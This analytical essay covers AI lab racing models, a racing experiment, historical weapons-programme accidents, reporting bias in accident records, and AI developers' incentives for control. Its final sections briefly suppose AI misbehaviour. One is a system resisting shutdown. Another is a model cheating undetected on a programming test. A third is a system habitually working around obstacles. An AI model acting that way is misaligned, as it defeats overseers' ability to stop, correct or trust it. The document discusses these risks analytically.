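Gan distinguishes two reasons for racing. The first is that a laboratory that arrives earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize. The second is an externality, because a catastrophe would destroy every laboratory's business, but each laboratory considers only its own loss when choosing its speed.

Gan measures both by asking how much safety a month of delay must bring before a laboratory accepts it. A racing laboratory accepts the month only if it lowers the total danger by at least

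Nr + κ(N − 1)w

N is the number of laboratories and r is how much they discount the future each month. The contest is represented by κ, which measures how strongly a month's head start improves the odds of winning, and w, the prize's share of everything the industry stands to gain. Gan's main example has three laboratories, with r at 0.25%, κ at 0.075 and w at one half. The minimum reduction is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%. Under a common rule that set one speed for all three, they would accept a month's delay for a reduction of 0.25%, because none would fall behind a rival.

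The next table shows what happens when Gan removes each force. In it, "research" means the share of computing power that a laboratory spends on making its systems more capable.

| Forces at work | Research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Contest and externality | 50% | 75% |
| Contest only | 3.1% | 33% |
| Externality only | 0.33% | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.06% | 6% |

If Gan removes the contest first, the chance of catastrophe falls by 63 of the 69 percentage points that separate racing from the common rule, or 91% of the gap. If Gan removes the externality first, the contest accounts for only 39% of the gap. The contest's share depends on the order because the two forces multiply each other. A laboratory that counts only a third of the danger it creates gives three times as much relative weight to everything it gains from speed, including the prize. Averaged over both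 orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap.

These percentages depend on assumed values. The 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose κ so that the laboratories would spend half their computing power on research. If the chance of catastrophe is 25% instead, the contest's average share falls to 44%. The more reliable finding is that neither force alone produces racing anywhere near the assumed speed.

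The common rule also doesn't guarantee adequate control, because it serves the laboratories' joint interests and leaves out harm to everyone else. The remaining 6% is therefore the risk that the three would choose if they acted as one company. Tan similarly argues that either of his two developers would deploy too early even if it deployed only when its own expected gain was positive, because it would ignore the harm to the other.

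Risk falls much less when one laboratory slows down than when all of them do. If one of the three slowed to the speed set by the common rule, the others would cut research from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the improvement under the common rule. The laboratory that slowed down would bear most of the loss, so self-interest gives it little reason to go first.

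Extra safety work can also encourage speed. When Gan makes every laboratory spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, they raise research to the maximum of 75%, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54%. The chance would be 4% if they spent the same 25% under a common rule on speed. Gan therefore expects that the White House accord of September 2026 will not slow the race, because it calls for safety audits but does not limit speed.

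In theory, laboratories could also remove both forces by publishing every advance immediately. No laboratory could then get ahead, and each would bear the full danger of its own research because its discoveries would speed up everyone. Gan acknowledges that laboratories actually publish more slowly and less completely, and that foreign rivals could use the results. A secretive developer would benefit from what others published without publishing its own work.

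### An experiment with paired volunteers

People may not behave as the models predict, and there is little direct evidence about how they act in a race of this kind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment that paired volunteers recruited online as rival technology companies. In each round, both players chose safe or unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved a player forward one and a half steps and paid more in that round. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each one.

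Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units of play money, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Even with the 90% maximum, players had a strong incentive to choose unsafely. In a nine-round race against a rival who always played safe, a player who also always played safe would tie and earn 59 units. A player who made one unsafe choice would win by half a step, with only a 10% risk of a setback, and earn about 99 units on average.

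The researchers registered two main predictions before collecting data, and the results supported neither. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. Players in both groups chose unsafe development about 56% of the time in the main analysis, which covered 2,888 decisions by 338 participants from the second round onwards. The researchers also expected a separate test of people's taste for gambling to predict their choices, but it did not.

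The researchers added the 10% group later, after players did not behave as their original model predicted. Unsafe choices rose to 64%, a difference that was significant in a simple comparison of the groups but not in regressions that allowed for players' backgrounds and earlier events in the race. The groups also differed in makeup, with about 69% of players in the 10% group coming from South Africa, compared with 23% in the 60% group. The results are therefore only weak evidence that people respond to the size of a private risk.

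The findings about rivalry come from exploratory analyses, which the researchers chose after seeing that their predictions had failed. Players were more likely to choose unsafe development if their rival had just done so. In one simpler regression, a rival's unsafe choice multiplied the odds of an unsafe choice in the next round by about 2.4. In the model registered in advance, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others, the factor was only about 1.3 and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). Some of the apparent copying may therefore reflect pairs in which both players liked taking risks.

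The evidence is even weaker for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe choices. The effect was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another, and it applied when both players had chosen safe development in the previous round. Among players who had just made an unsafe choice, those further ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to make another.

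Every player in the experiment also had a rival, so it does not measure how much rivalry itself adds to risk-taking. It also cannot settle whether Tan or Fudenberg and Koh are right, because only winners could suffer a setback. A player who held back and lost was completely safe, whereas a developer that loses an AI race could still die in the winner's accident.

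## What deadlines did to safety in weapons programmes

Safety can decline in a real organisation without anyone deciding to reduce it, whereas race models treat it as a single quantity that a developer can raise or lower. Testing usually comes last, so when the deadline is fixed, earlier delays shorten it. If a two-year project reserves its last six months for tests and the design work runs four months late, only two months remain. Managers can also meet a date by running equipment harder than its designers intended, as happened in the rush for plutonium at Mayak, or by not acting on a warning until the date has passed.

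It matters for the self-interest argument whether the people in charge misjudged the danger or accepted it. Better information might have corrected a misjudgement, but it would not have stopped someone who knew the risk and accepted it.

### Windscale and the hydrogen bomb

Britain made the plutonium for its first atomic bomb in two reactors at Windscale, on the coast of north-west England. Each reactor, or pile, was a huge block of graphite with horizontal channels that held uranium in aluminium cans. Fans blew air through the channels to cool the cans, and the air left through a chimney 120 metres high. The designers had rejected water cooling, which the American reactors at Hanford used, partly because a reactor that lost its water could run out of control. Air cooling looked safer, and it also saved the project perhaps two years.

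The British government wanted a bomb by 1952. *BBC documentary reveals government reckless in drive for nuclear weapons* (Johnson, 2008) reports that builders started work on the reactors before scientists at Harwell, the national atomic laboratory, had finished the research. In 1950, under time pressure, workers clipped about a million cooling fins on the fuel cans. Lowry (2017) takes this figure from Lorna Arnold, the atomic authority's official historian. The smaller fins absorbed fewer of the neutrons that kept the reaction going, but they also carried away less heat.

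In 1954 the government decided to build a hydrogen bomb as well. This required tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, which the piles had not been designed to make. A ban on nuclear tests looked possible from 1958, and there was no time to build a new reactor. The staff therefore loaded one of the piles with cartridges of lithium and magnesium, which burn easily. As demand grew (fivefold, by Johnson's account), engineers reduced the aluminium around the cartridges to fit more material inside. Technical staff warned that the new cartridges were dangerous, but their superiors went ahead.

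Johnson adds that Christopher Hinton, the engineer in charge of building the piles, resigned within weeks of a bomb test in 1957. But Hinton left to run the national electricity industry, which would be enough to explain his resignation. Johnson also writes for a socialist website and blames the government throughout.

### The fire

Graphite stores energy when neutrons strike it, and can release that energy suddenly as heat. The piles' designers had not allowed for this. The staff used the reactor to heat the graphite so that the energy came out gradually, a procedure called a Wigner release. Nuclear Engineering International says that the operator in charge had no written instructions except a memo of fewer than a hundred words. The pile also had too few instruments for a Wigner release, and engineers had placed its thermometers to suit normal running.

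On 7 October 1957 the operators began their eighth release. The next day they thought the graphite was cooling too soon, so they heated it again. But parts of it were still getting hotter, and something inside caught fire. The operators didn't discover the fire until 10 October, by which time the cooling fans had been feeding it air.

Tom Tuohy, the deputy general manager, took off his radiation badge so that nobody could send him home for exceeding the dose limit. He climbed to the top of the pile, looked down through the inspection holes and judged that about 120 channels were burning. Workers tried to push the burning cans out with steel rods. They also tried carbon dioxide, which had no obvious effect. Water might have caused an explosion, but Tuohy feared that the concrete shield around the pile would collapse, so he had hoses turned on. The fire died after he also switched off the fans.

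Nobody died at the time. The main danger to people outside the site was radioactive iodine in milk, so officials banned milk from the worst-affected area for about six weeks and poured about three million litres down drains. *Thyroid cancer incidence in cohorts exposed in childhood to 131I* (McNally, Wakeford and colleagues, 2024) covers 4,709 people born between 1950 and 1958 in the more contaminated parts of the county. Five developed thyroid cancer between 1981 and 2020, a rate about a third lower than in the rest of the county. With so few cases, the study cannot rule out a rate up to 56% higher. Calculations from the amount of radiation released suggest about 100 eventual cancer deaths from all forms of exposure. A later estimate of the release, reported in Physics Today's *Windscale radiation leak twice as dangerous than previously thought* (2007), would add several dozen cancer cases.

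### The filters on the chimneys

The toll would probably have been higher if Terence Price, a junior physicist newly recruited to Harwell, had not objected to the design in 1947. He calculated what would happen if a pile caught fire and its chimney blew the smoke across the countryside. Leonard Owen, who chaired the design committee, told him not to be silly, saying nobody could filter two tons of air a second.

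Price took his worry to his superiors, and it reached Sir John Cockcroft, the head of Harwell. Cockcroft came back from a trip to the United States convinced that the chimneys needed filters. By then construction was so far along that the filters had to go at the top, which gave the chimneys their square bulges. Hinton's office called the filters "Cockcroft's follies". By a common estimate, they caught about 95% of the radioactive dust in 1957, though much of the iodine escaped as vapour.

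Hinton's engineers had to finish the piles on time, and they regarded the filters as a waste. Price's warning succeeded because he could take it to Cockcroft, who was senior enough to insist on the filters and was not responsible for the construction schedule. No one in a similar position successfully backed the warnings about the tritium cartridges.

### What Macmillan published

The atomic authority asked Sir William Penney to investigate the fire. Penney led the design of Britain's bombs and was therefore the main customer for Windscale's plutonium. His committee nevertheless interviewed 37 people in ten days and wrote a report that Harold Macmillan, the prime minister, described as having "scrupulous honesty, even ruthlessness". The report blamed the second heating, which it said came too soon and too fast, and severely criticised how the site was organised.

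Macmillan kept the report secret, even from Hinton. He told Parliament on 8 November that he wanted to give "the fullest possible information" (Hansard, 1957), and he published a less technical version. In his introduction, he attributed the accident partly to inadequate instruments and partly to misjudgements by staff. Richard Wakeford, quoted in IOP Publishing's *journal marks 60th anniversary of the first serious nuclear accidents* (2017), explains that Macmillan was negotiating with the United States to resume nuclear co-operation and feared that the report's list of failings would spoil his chances. The two countries resumed co-operation in 1958. The public could not read the full report until January 1988.

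When an MP asked for an independent committee to investigate any future accident, Macmillan replied that all the real experts worked for the atomic authority in one way or another. Even so, the Windscale fire led to a separate nuclear inspectorate. *The legacy of Windscale Pile No. 1* (American Nuclear Society, 2025) credits the fire with inspiring later work on safety culture and risk assessment.

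It is less certain that work on the hydrogen bomb caused the fire. Johnson says Penney attributed it to the changes made for tritium. But Penney thought a can of ordinary uranium had most likely failed first, with a lithium-magnesium cartridge as a second possibility. Arnold concluded that the exact cause was still unclear. If the uranium burned first, haste contributed mainly because the builders finished the pile before anyone understood its graphite, and its owners kept running it with poor instruments.

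The people in charge at Windscale seem to have made both kinds of error. The operators misjudged the second heating because their thermometers gave misleading readings. The officials who ordered more tritium had heard that the cartridges could burn and accepted some danger of fire, though probably not of one this large. Arnold thought an accident had become inevitable and that the government had unfairly blamed the operators.

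### When a shortcut starts to look normal

The operators had reheated the graphite during earlier releases without causing a fire. In a 1996 book about the space shuttle Challenger, the sociologist Diane Vaughan described how such experience can mislead people. Challenger broke up after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets on several earlier flights. The design did not allow for any damage, but the shuttles came back safely, so engineers and managers gradually came to accept some. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

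Vaughan found that managers at NASA, the American space agency, had mostly followed their own rules and believed the risk was acceptable, although many people had assumed they knowingly gambled with the crew's lives to keep to the launch schedule. The schedule still mattered, because it discouraged managers from stopping to find out why the seals were failing. In her account, pressure changes what people believe about a danger, so they later accept it without feeling that they are taking a chance.

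A run of successes is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If a Windscale operator at first thought each release equally likely to carry a 10% risk of fire or none, seven releases without a fire should not have settled the question, because even at 10% that would happen 48% of the time (0.9⁷). The operator should still have put the chance that releases were dangerous at about one in three (0.48 ÷ 1.48), which makes the risk of fire in the eighth about 3%. The pile was also ageing and its contents had changed, so the true risk may have been rising, and a successful release in 1954 was little evidence about the risk of one in 1957.

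### The Nedelin disaster

Three years after the Windscale fire, a Soviet crew prepared to launch a missile that had never flown, so it had no earlier successes to reassure it. The missile, the R-16, could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Its designer, Mikhail Yangel, and Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the Soviet missile forces, wanted to launch the first one before 7 November 1960, the anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution. RussianSpaceWeb's *Nedelin's disaster* describes the launch as a planned present to Nikita Khrushchev.

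The date was not a military necessity. Air & Space Magazine's *The Nedelin Disaster* (2010) cites the rocket designer Boris Chertok, who wrote that work on the R-16 was ahead of schedule. Yangel nonetheless sent the missile to the test range at Tyuratam, in Kazakhstan, with many technical problems unsolved.

On 23 October the crew filled the missile with poisonous, highly corrosive propellants that burst into flame when they met. The fuel soon leaked at more than 140 drops a minute, which the managers judged acceptable. Then a faulty control panel burst the wrong set of the membranes that kept propellant out of the engine pipes. The missile could now stay fuelled for only about two days. A current distributor also failed, and charges on some of the engine valves went off by themselves.

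The launch crew had no procedure for draining the tanks, and the corrosive propellant would have left the missile unusable for another attempt. General Konstantin Gerchik, the head of the range, later said that his team had proposed draining the missile anyway and that their superiors refused. Nedelin reportedly shouted that there would be no chance to do such things in a nuclear war. The crew replaced the valves and the distributor while the tanks were still full.

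The next evening the launch was delayed by another 30 minutes. Nedelin had received at least two calls from the Kremlin that day, possibly from Khrushchev. He left the observation post, 800 metres away, and was driven to the pad to find out what was happening. Gerchik ordered a chair for him, and he sat 15 to 20 metres from the missile. His subordinates followed him. Safety rules required everyone without a task there to leave, but Gerchik could not enforce them against his commander, and about 250 people were near the missile.

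The technicians were now doing several jobs at once. By one account, they could not consult the only available diagram of the electrical system, because guards had not let the engineer who had it onto the pad. After a test, someone had left a switch that controlled the order of in-flight events in the wrong position. The missile's batteries were already on when a technician reset the switch, and resetting it ignited the second-stage engine. The flame burned through the fuel tank below and the missile exploded.

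Nedelin was killed, as was Boris Konoplev, who had designed the control system. Yangel survived because he had gone for a cigarette with two colleagues, who apparently hoped to talk him into another delay.

| Source of the figure | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Official list of October 1960, with later deaths and two bodies found afterwards | 92 |
| State commission of 1994 | 78 |
| Range given by The Space Review | 60 to 150 |

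The best figure is probably 92, because it is based on a list of names that officials drew up within days and kept secret. The Space Review gives a wide range because the fire left so little to identify. Newspapers reported that Nedelin had died in a plane crash, and officials advised the other victims' families to tell the same story. At first officials would not tell the hospital which chemical had poisoned the survivors. The Soviet press did not reveal the truth until 1989.

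### Why the marshal stayed

Nedelin's case is among the hardest for the self-interest argument to explain. He had the authority to stop the launch, knew about many of the faults and was in as much danger as anyone on the pad. He could also have watched from 800 metres away without delaying the launch. Since he sat beside the missile instead, he probably either thought an explosion was unlikely or believed that his presence would hurry the technicians.

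The official investigation supports the view that he misjudged the danger. It found that managers had been too confident in the missile's safety and had made decisions without proper analysis. Yet his remark about nuclear war suggests he knew that working on a fuelled missile was dangerous and thought soldiers should put up with it. He probably accepted a risk he had badly underestimated. Konoplev, who knew far more about the electrical system, made the same mistake, so rank and ignorance of engineering cannot fully explain it.

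By staying at the pad, Nedelin also put others in danger, because his presence made it harder for them to leave or object. His subordinates could easily have taken it as proof that the missile was safe. Some of his associates defended his decision to go there as devotion to the work, and soldiers often admire a commander who shares their risks. But a leader's exposure to danger leads to caution only if the leader treats the danger as a reason to stop.

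Leonid Brezhnev, who led the investigation, said that nobody would be punished because the guilty had already been punished. His commission recommended further tests and better safety measures, but it also wanted the damaged pad restored within 10 to 15 days and launches to resume in November.

### Castle Bravo: a mistake about physics

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. It exploded with a force equal to 15 million tons of TNT, two and a half times the calculated 6 million. The fuel contained two kinds of lithium, one of which its designers had assumed was inert. Under the fast neutrons of the explosion, that lithium produced extra tritium, which fed the reaction.

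Ignorance caused this more than haste did. The United States was competing with the Soviet Union, which had tested a bomb with some fusion fuel the previous August. A slower programme would have had more time for laboratory measurements, but that would have helped only if someone had thought to measure how that kind of lithium behaved, and the designers believed they already knew. At Tyuratam, by contrast, the faults were obvious, and the crew needed only permission to stop.

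In the hours before the test, forecasters reported that the winds had become less favourable and that some were blowing towards Rongelap, an inhabited atoll about 150 kilometres to the east. The commanders went ahead. American forces had evacuated Rongelap before much smaller tests in 1946, but not before this one. The commanders misjudged the size of the bomb, but they knew about the wind and accepted the risk that it would carry fallout towards the islanders. A bomb of the expected size would also have produced fallout, though less of it.

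Alvin Graves, the test's scientific director, had stood close to Louis Slotin during the fatal accident at Los Alamos in 1946 and received a large dose of radiation. He knew the danger from experience, but the islanders faced most of it in this test.

White radioactive ash fell on Rongelap within hours, and children played in it. American forces took the islanders away about two days later, after many had developed nausea and burns. In all, the fallout reached about 240 islanders and 28 American servicemen at a weather station. Many of the Rongelap children later developed thyroid tumours. The ash also covered the Daigo Fukuryu Maru, a Japanese fishing boat outside the danger zone the Americans had declared. All 23 crew members developed radiation sickness, and the chief radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September. The programme's own firing party had to shelter in its bunker for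 hours.

### Programmes that did wait

Leaders under pressure have sometimes delayed for safety. The first atomic test, Trinity, was due at 4 a.m. on 16 July 1945. President Truman was at Potsdam, about to meet Stalin, and General Groves badly wanted to send him a result. But a thunderstorm was passing over the site in New Mexico, and rain could have brought concentrated fallout down on people nearby. Groves and Oppenheimer waited 90 minutes, until the weather had improved. The storm also threatened the electrical connections and the measurements, so the delay also protected the test. Fallout still reached ranches downwind, whose owners had received no warning.

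Programmes waited longer after accidents. After Castle Bravo, the Americans enlarged the danger zone to nearly 1,400 kilometres across and delayed the next test, Castle Romeo, by about two weeks to wait for suitable winds. By then the fishermen had returned to Japan and the fallout was international news, so concern about another scandal may have influenced the decision as much as concern for the islanders. Brezhnev's commission had hoped the Soviet R-16 would fly in November 1960, but it did not fly until February 1961.

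At Windscale, the authority also shut the second pile, which the fire had not touched, and never restarted either. Britain tested its next hydrogen bomb in April 1958, although The Press (1957) had repeated a London newspaper's claim that the loss of bomb fuel had forced Britain to call off its tests and that they would probably not resume until the piles restarted. The shutdown disrupted the weapons programme less than the newspaper supposed because new reactors at Calder Hall, next to the piles, could already make plutonium.

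## What the accident records can and cannot show

Historians know a great deal about Windscale, Tyuratam and Bikini because so much went wrong there. Disasters like these show how a programme can fail, but not how often it failed or whether secret programmes had more accidents than open ones. To find out, researchers would need a full count of accidents in both kinds of programme and a measure of how much dangerous work each kind did. They have tried to compile the counts, mainly for criticality accidents and laboratory infections.

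### Criticality accidents before and after the Cold War

*A Review of Criticality Accidents* (Stratton and Smith, 1989) described 41 accidents from around the world, 33 of them American and only one Soviet. Stratton and Smith could date the Soviet accident only to 1953 or 1954, and they did not know where or why it happened.

The next edition, *A Review of Criticality Accidents 2000 Revision* (McLaughlin, Monahan and colleagues, 2000), came out after the Soviet Union collapsed, and Russian specialists helped to write it. It draws on original Russian notes and on long conversations, some over dinner at an author's home in Los Alamos, with people who remembered the accidents. The American Nuclear Society calls it the most authoritative publication on the subject.

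| Country | All accidents, 1989 edition | All accidents, 2000 edition | In processing plants, 2000 edition | In research reactors and experiments, 2000 edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 33 | 33 | 7 | 26 |
| Soviet Union and Russia | 1 | 19 | 13 | 6 |
| Other countries | 7 | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 41 | 60 | 22 | 38 |

Of the 19 Russian accidents, two happened in 1997 and the other 17 before the 1989 edition, which included at most one of them. Soviet processing plants had had 12 accidents by then, but anyone who compared plants in 1989 would have found seven American accidents and no Soviet ones, and might have concluded that the Soviet plants were safer.

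The newer figures do not show that the Soviet plants were more dangerous, either. If an accident was equally likely in either country, a split at least as uneven as 13 to 7 would still occur by chance roughly a quarter of the time. The count also doesn't adjust for how much work the plants did. If the Soviet plants handled twice as much material as the American ones, they had slightly fewer accidents per unit of material.

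For reactors and experiments, by contrast, the records list 26 American accidents and six Russian ones. Los Alamos had 12 of the 26. Once its experimenters worked by remote control, they circulated accounts of their mishaps so that others would not repeat them. A laboratory that writes up accidents in which nobody is hurt will look worse in such records than one that keeps quiet about them.

The lists also cover only criticality accidents, which leaves out the Windscale fire and the waste explosion at Mayak. Both editions exclude large power reactors from their counts, so Chernobyl is missing too. Mayak's dumping of waste into the Techa harmed far more people than most accidents do, but it would not appear on any list of accidents because it was deliberate.

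### Seventy-one events with dangerous pathogens

The records of accidents with germs are patchier. Manheim and Lewis (2022), in *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, gathered 71 events from official reports, journals, books and newspapers. They did not search systematically, and they included a few deliberate attacks as well as accidents. They found only one well-documented accident in a state weapons programme, the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk, whose death toll is still disputed.

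That number is low partly because of how they classified the events. They list a Marburg infection in 1990 at Koltsovo, the home of the Vector institute, as an accident in defensive research, although Vector worked for the Soviet weapons programme. They omit Nikolai Ustinov's death from the same virus at Vector two years earlier. Counting both would bring the total to three, still tiny for a programme that employed tens of thousands of people.

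About 50 of the 71 events happened in the United States. Manheim and Lewis think this is partly because so much of the research takes place there, and partly because Americans can demand official records. Many of their cases come from the Sunshine Project, a campaign group that asked American universities for accident records from 2003 onwards and received only a fraction of them. The list has 16 events from the 27 years up to 2001 and 55 from the next 15 years. Laboratories expanded this kind of research after someone posted anthrax to American politicians and journalists in 2001, but Manheim and Lewis think the list has few earlier events mainly because records are missing.

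Official figures can rise just as steeply. American laboratories reported no possible releases of the most tightly regulated pathogens and toxins in 2003 and 192 in 2009, according to the National Research Council's *Protecting the Frontline in Biodefense Research* (2011). The council attributes the rise at least partly to a broad definition of a release and to growth in research.

Even careful searches miss most cases. Another team's review of medical journals found only three of Manheim and Lewis's 71 events. *Effective methods for the inactivation of Francisella tularensis* cites a count of just 27 laboratory infections in the Asia-Pacific region between 1982 and 2016. Yet researchers in Belgium who anonymously surveyed laboratory staff about a five-year period learned of 74 to 95 infections that nobody had made public. The public record for Belgium had three, so only about 3 or 4% of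 the infections its laboratory workers could remember had been published. Belgium is an open democracy, most of these workers had nothing to do with weapons, and their laboratories, unlike a programme that breaks a treaty, did not have to hide their own existence.

### How reporting distorts a comparison

Suppose two programmes do the same amount of work and each has 100 accidents. The open one reports 80% of them and the secret one reports 10%. To the public, the open programme appears eight times as dangerous, though the two are equally safe. If the secret programme were really eight times as dangerous, the two would appear equally dangerous.

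| Programme | Accidents | Share reported | Accidents on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 100 | 80% | 80 |
| Secret and equally safe | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| Secret and eight times as dangerous | 800 | 10% | 80 |

One could correct for this by dividing each reported number by the share of accidents reported, but calculating that share requires knowing how many accidents the programme hid.

Deaths are harder to hide than spills, which causes a second distortion. Suppose five of the 100 accidents in each programme were fatal and all five became public. Fatal accidents would then make up 6% of the open programme's record and 50% of the secret one's. The secret programme would seem to have had few but unusually severe accidents. The Soviet germ programme has left roughly that impression, and would have done so whether or not its accidents were unusually severe.

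### The infections at Fort Detrick

The best record from a secret germ-weapons programme is American. In January 1946 the War Department revealed the programme and said that "extraordinary precautions" had kept the number of infections needing treatment to 60. Its statement, reprinted in Franz, Parrott and Takafuji's *The U.S. Biological Warfare and Biological Defense Programs*, also mentions 159 accidental exposures.

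The work at Fort Detrick, in Maryland, continued until 1969, and sources disagree slightly about the total number of infections. Manheim and Lewis cite 423. *Managing Occupational Exposures to Potential Bioterrorist Agents*, a 2004 press release from USAMRIID, the army institute that succeeded the weapons laboratories, gives 452, or about 16 a year. *Germs*, a book about biological weapons, gives 456, three of them fatal. The three men died in 1951, 1959 and 1964, but the public heard about their deaths only in the 1970s, when Congress put pressure on the army.

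These totals are high partly because Fort Detrick looked hard for infections. According to the National Research Council, annual blood tests of staff revealed infections that had caused no symptoms. Doctors assumed that any infection came from the laboratory until they could prove otherwise. Treatment was free, and nobody faced punishment for reporting an exposure.

The programme had another reason to keep good records. The Military Health System's *Human Subject Research at Fort Detrick* (2015) explains that until 1953 the programme's research on humans consisted of observing workers who had been in accidents. The army learned something from each infection about how its germs affected people, so the careful records are not simply evidence of concern for the staff.

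The records show that the programme learned to protect its workers. Rusnak, Kortepeter and colleagues (2004), in *Risk of occupationally acquired illnesses from biological threat agents*, found that protective clothing and training prevented most infections with anthrax and plague. Tularaemia, which a person can catch from about ten inhaled bacteria, kept infecting about 15 people a year even after the laboratories installed safety cabinets. A better vaccine, introduced in 1959, cut this to about one a year. The National Research Council reports that the rate of the most serious form of the disease fell from 5.7 cases per 1,000 workers at risk to 0.27. Few of the other records include the number of people at risk, which is needed to calculate a rate.

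After 1969 the laboratories at Fort Detrick turned to defensive research, much of it unclassified, and from 1989 to 2002 they had only five confirmed infections. The earlier weapons scientists had worked with much higher concentrations of germs, often without the vaccines and equipment of later decades. We therefore cannot tell how much of the improvement, if any, came from greater openness.

Nobody has published a comparable record for the Soviet programme. Fort Detrick had about 3,900 staff in 1943, and Smithson estimates that the Soviet programme had 65,000. At a rate of 16 infections a year per 3,900 staff, the Soviet programme would have had more than 250 a year. Better vaccines and sealed suites may well have kept the number lower, but even a tenth of that rate would mean more than 25 a year, and outsiders know of only a handful in total.

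### Choosing cases because they were disasters

Dhawan and colleagues count 70 reported leaks from laboratories between 1901 and 2024. In 80% of them people outside the laboratory fell ill, and in 41% someone died. By contrast, only seven of the 395 American release reports from 2003 to 2009 mentioned an infection. A leak is usually included in historical records because it made people ill, whereas an American laboratory had to report a spill even if it harmed nobody.

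Dhawan and colleagues examined seven of the 70 leaks closely, choosing them because other researchers had already published plenty about them. They found between 13 and 19 warning signs in each, such as earlier safety problems and official delay. But laboratories with neglected maintenance may also go for years without a leak, and we cannot learn how many do by studying leaks alone. The same problem affects any argument from Sverdlovsk or Chernobyl. To learn how much more dangerous it is to ignore warnings, someone would also have to study facilities where people ignored them and had no accident.

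### What a fair comparison would need

Accident counts therefore do not settle whether secret or authoritarian programmes were less safe. Secrecy and authoritarianism are also hard to separate, because the American weapons programmes were secret too. A fair test would compare accidents per hour worked or per experiment, for similar work in similar years, using evidence that did not depend on anyone's willingness to report.

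Some kinds of harm leave physical evidence that doesn't depend on what officials say, but near misses leave none. Radioactive strontium stays in a riverbed, so researchers could compare Mayak's pollution with Hanford's decades later. Old blood samples could also reveal past infections, if Russia kept any and let outsiders test them.

### A death at Mayak

The records are much better evidence that accidents happened to people who had strong reasons to avoid them. The 22 accidents in processing plants killed nine people, and three of the survivors had limbs amputated. McLaughlin and colleagues found that human error was the main cause in all 22, and that no accident had a single cause.

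One of the dead was a shift supervisor at Mayak. On the night of 10 December 1968 he learned that a tank held more plutonium than the safety limit allowed. He had two operators use improvised equipment, which the rules prohibited, to draw off some of the liquid into a vessel whose shape made a chain reaction possible. As one operator poured, he saw a flash of light and ran. The alarm sounded and everyone took shelter in a tunnel.

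The supervisor was now safe, but he insisted on going back. He tricked the radiation officer into leaving, entered the room alone and apparently tried to move or empty the vessel. This set off a larger burst of radiation, and he died about a month later. The operator survived but lost both legs and a hand. McLaughlin and colleagues, probably with this case in mind, blame at least one death on a supervisor's eagerness to put things right before management found out. If so, he feared his superiors more than a danger he had just seen.

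The same records contain some of the best evidence that self-interest improves safety. Both countries were having about one accident a year in their processing plants around 1960, but after the mid-1960s the rate fell to about one every ten years. Before the first Soviet accident, in 1953, nearly all Soviet vessels had shapes that favoured production over safety. By 1968 the plants had replaced more than 95% of them, even though the safer vessels were expensive and slowed the work. A secretive dictatorship paid to protect its workers, but only after a series of accidents over 15 years.

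### Why no accident rate carries over to AI

An accident rate from these programmes cannot be applied to AI developers because there is no common unit of work. Nobody can say how many training runs are equivalent to a year of handling plutonium. An AI accident also might not end the way these accidents did. A chain reaction in a liquid tends to weaken as the liquid heats up and forms bubbles, whereas an AI system that resists being shut down could become harder to stop over time.

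Averages are also a poor guide to the worst case. In 1977 an influenza virus that had vanished in the 1950s reappeared and infected millions of people. Manheim and Lewis consider it nearly certain that human activity released the virus, perhaps through a vaccine trial or a laboratory leak, but nobody knows exactly how. The illness was mostly mild, and many older people were already immune. That event infected far more people than the other 70 on their list combined, and without it, the list would have made pathogen accidents look like a local problem.

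The reporting problem, however, does apply to AI. Suppose an AI developer is equally likely to be safe, with one serious accident in a given period, or dangerous, with ten. If each accident has an 80% chance of becoming public, a clean record makes it almost certain that the developer is safe. If the chance is only 10%, a safe developer has a clean record 90% of the time and a dangerous one 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). An outsider who sees no accidents should still think there is a 28% chance that the developer is dangerous.

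## What AI developers have done so far

AI developers have a commercial or military reason to pay for control, even if they never think about catastrophe. A chatbot that ignores its instructions loses customers, and an armed drone that ignores its orders may attack the soldiers who launched it. The managers of Mayak, the Soviet plutonium plant, had no such reason to protect the Techa River, because poisoning it did not make their plutonium any less useful to the bomb programme. This difference is the best argument that AI developers, including hostile ones, will take more care than the nuclear weapons programmes did.

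*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) argues that companies have an incentive to align a system with its developer's intentions, because this can make the system both safer and more useful. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and engineers train it to give the kind they prefer. The method has made models better at summarising text and more likely to refuse harmful requests. A company that cared only about good summaries would still have had a reason to develop it.

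Hostile developers have the same motive. A secret police force that used AI to search for dissidents would want the AI to follow orders reliably, and could copy methods that companies had already paid to develop.

### Faults that customers do not notice

Customers complain about failures that are frequent, obvious and harmful to them, but a dangerous fault may be none of these. Suppose an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on its own) does something seriously harmful once in every 100,000 tasks. A customer who gives it 1,000 tasks has about a 1% chance of seeing this happen. If all its customers give it ten million tasks a day, the harm occurs about 100 times a day, and many of the victims may not be customers.

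Hidden faults can even make a system look better. A model that cheats on a programming test without anyone noticing will score higher than one that doesn't cheat. Guest and colleagues add that developers can measure usefulness more easily than large-scale risk, because users respond quickly and standard tests exist for many tasks. Other faults do little harm until a system becomes more capable. A system that habitually works around obstacles is a nuisance while it can only write text, but becomes a serious danger once it can break into computers.

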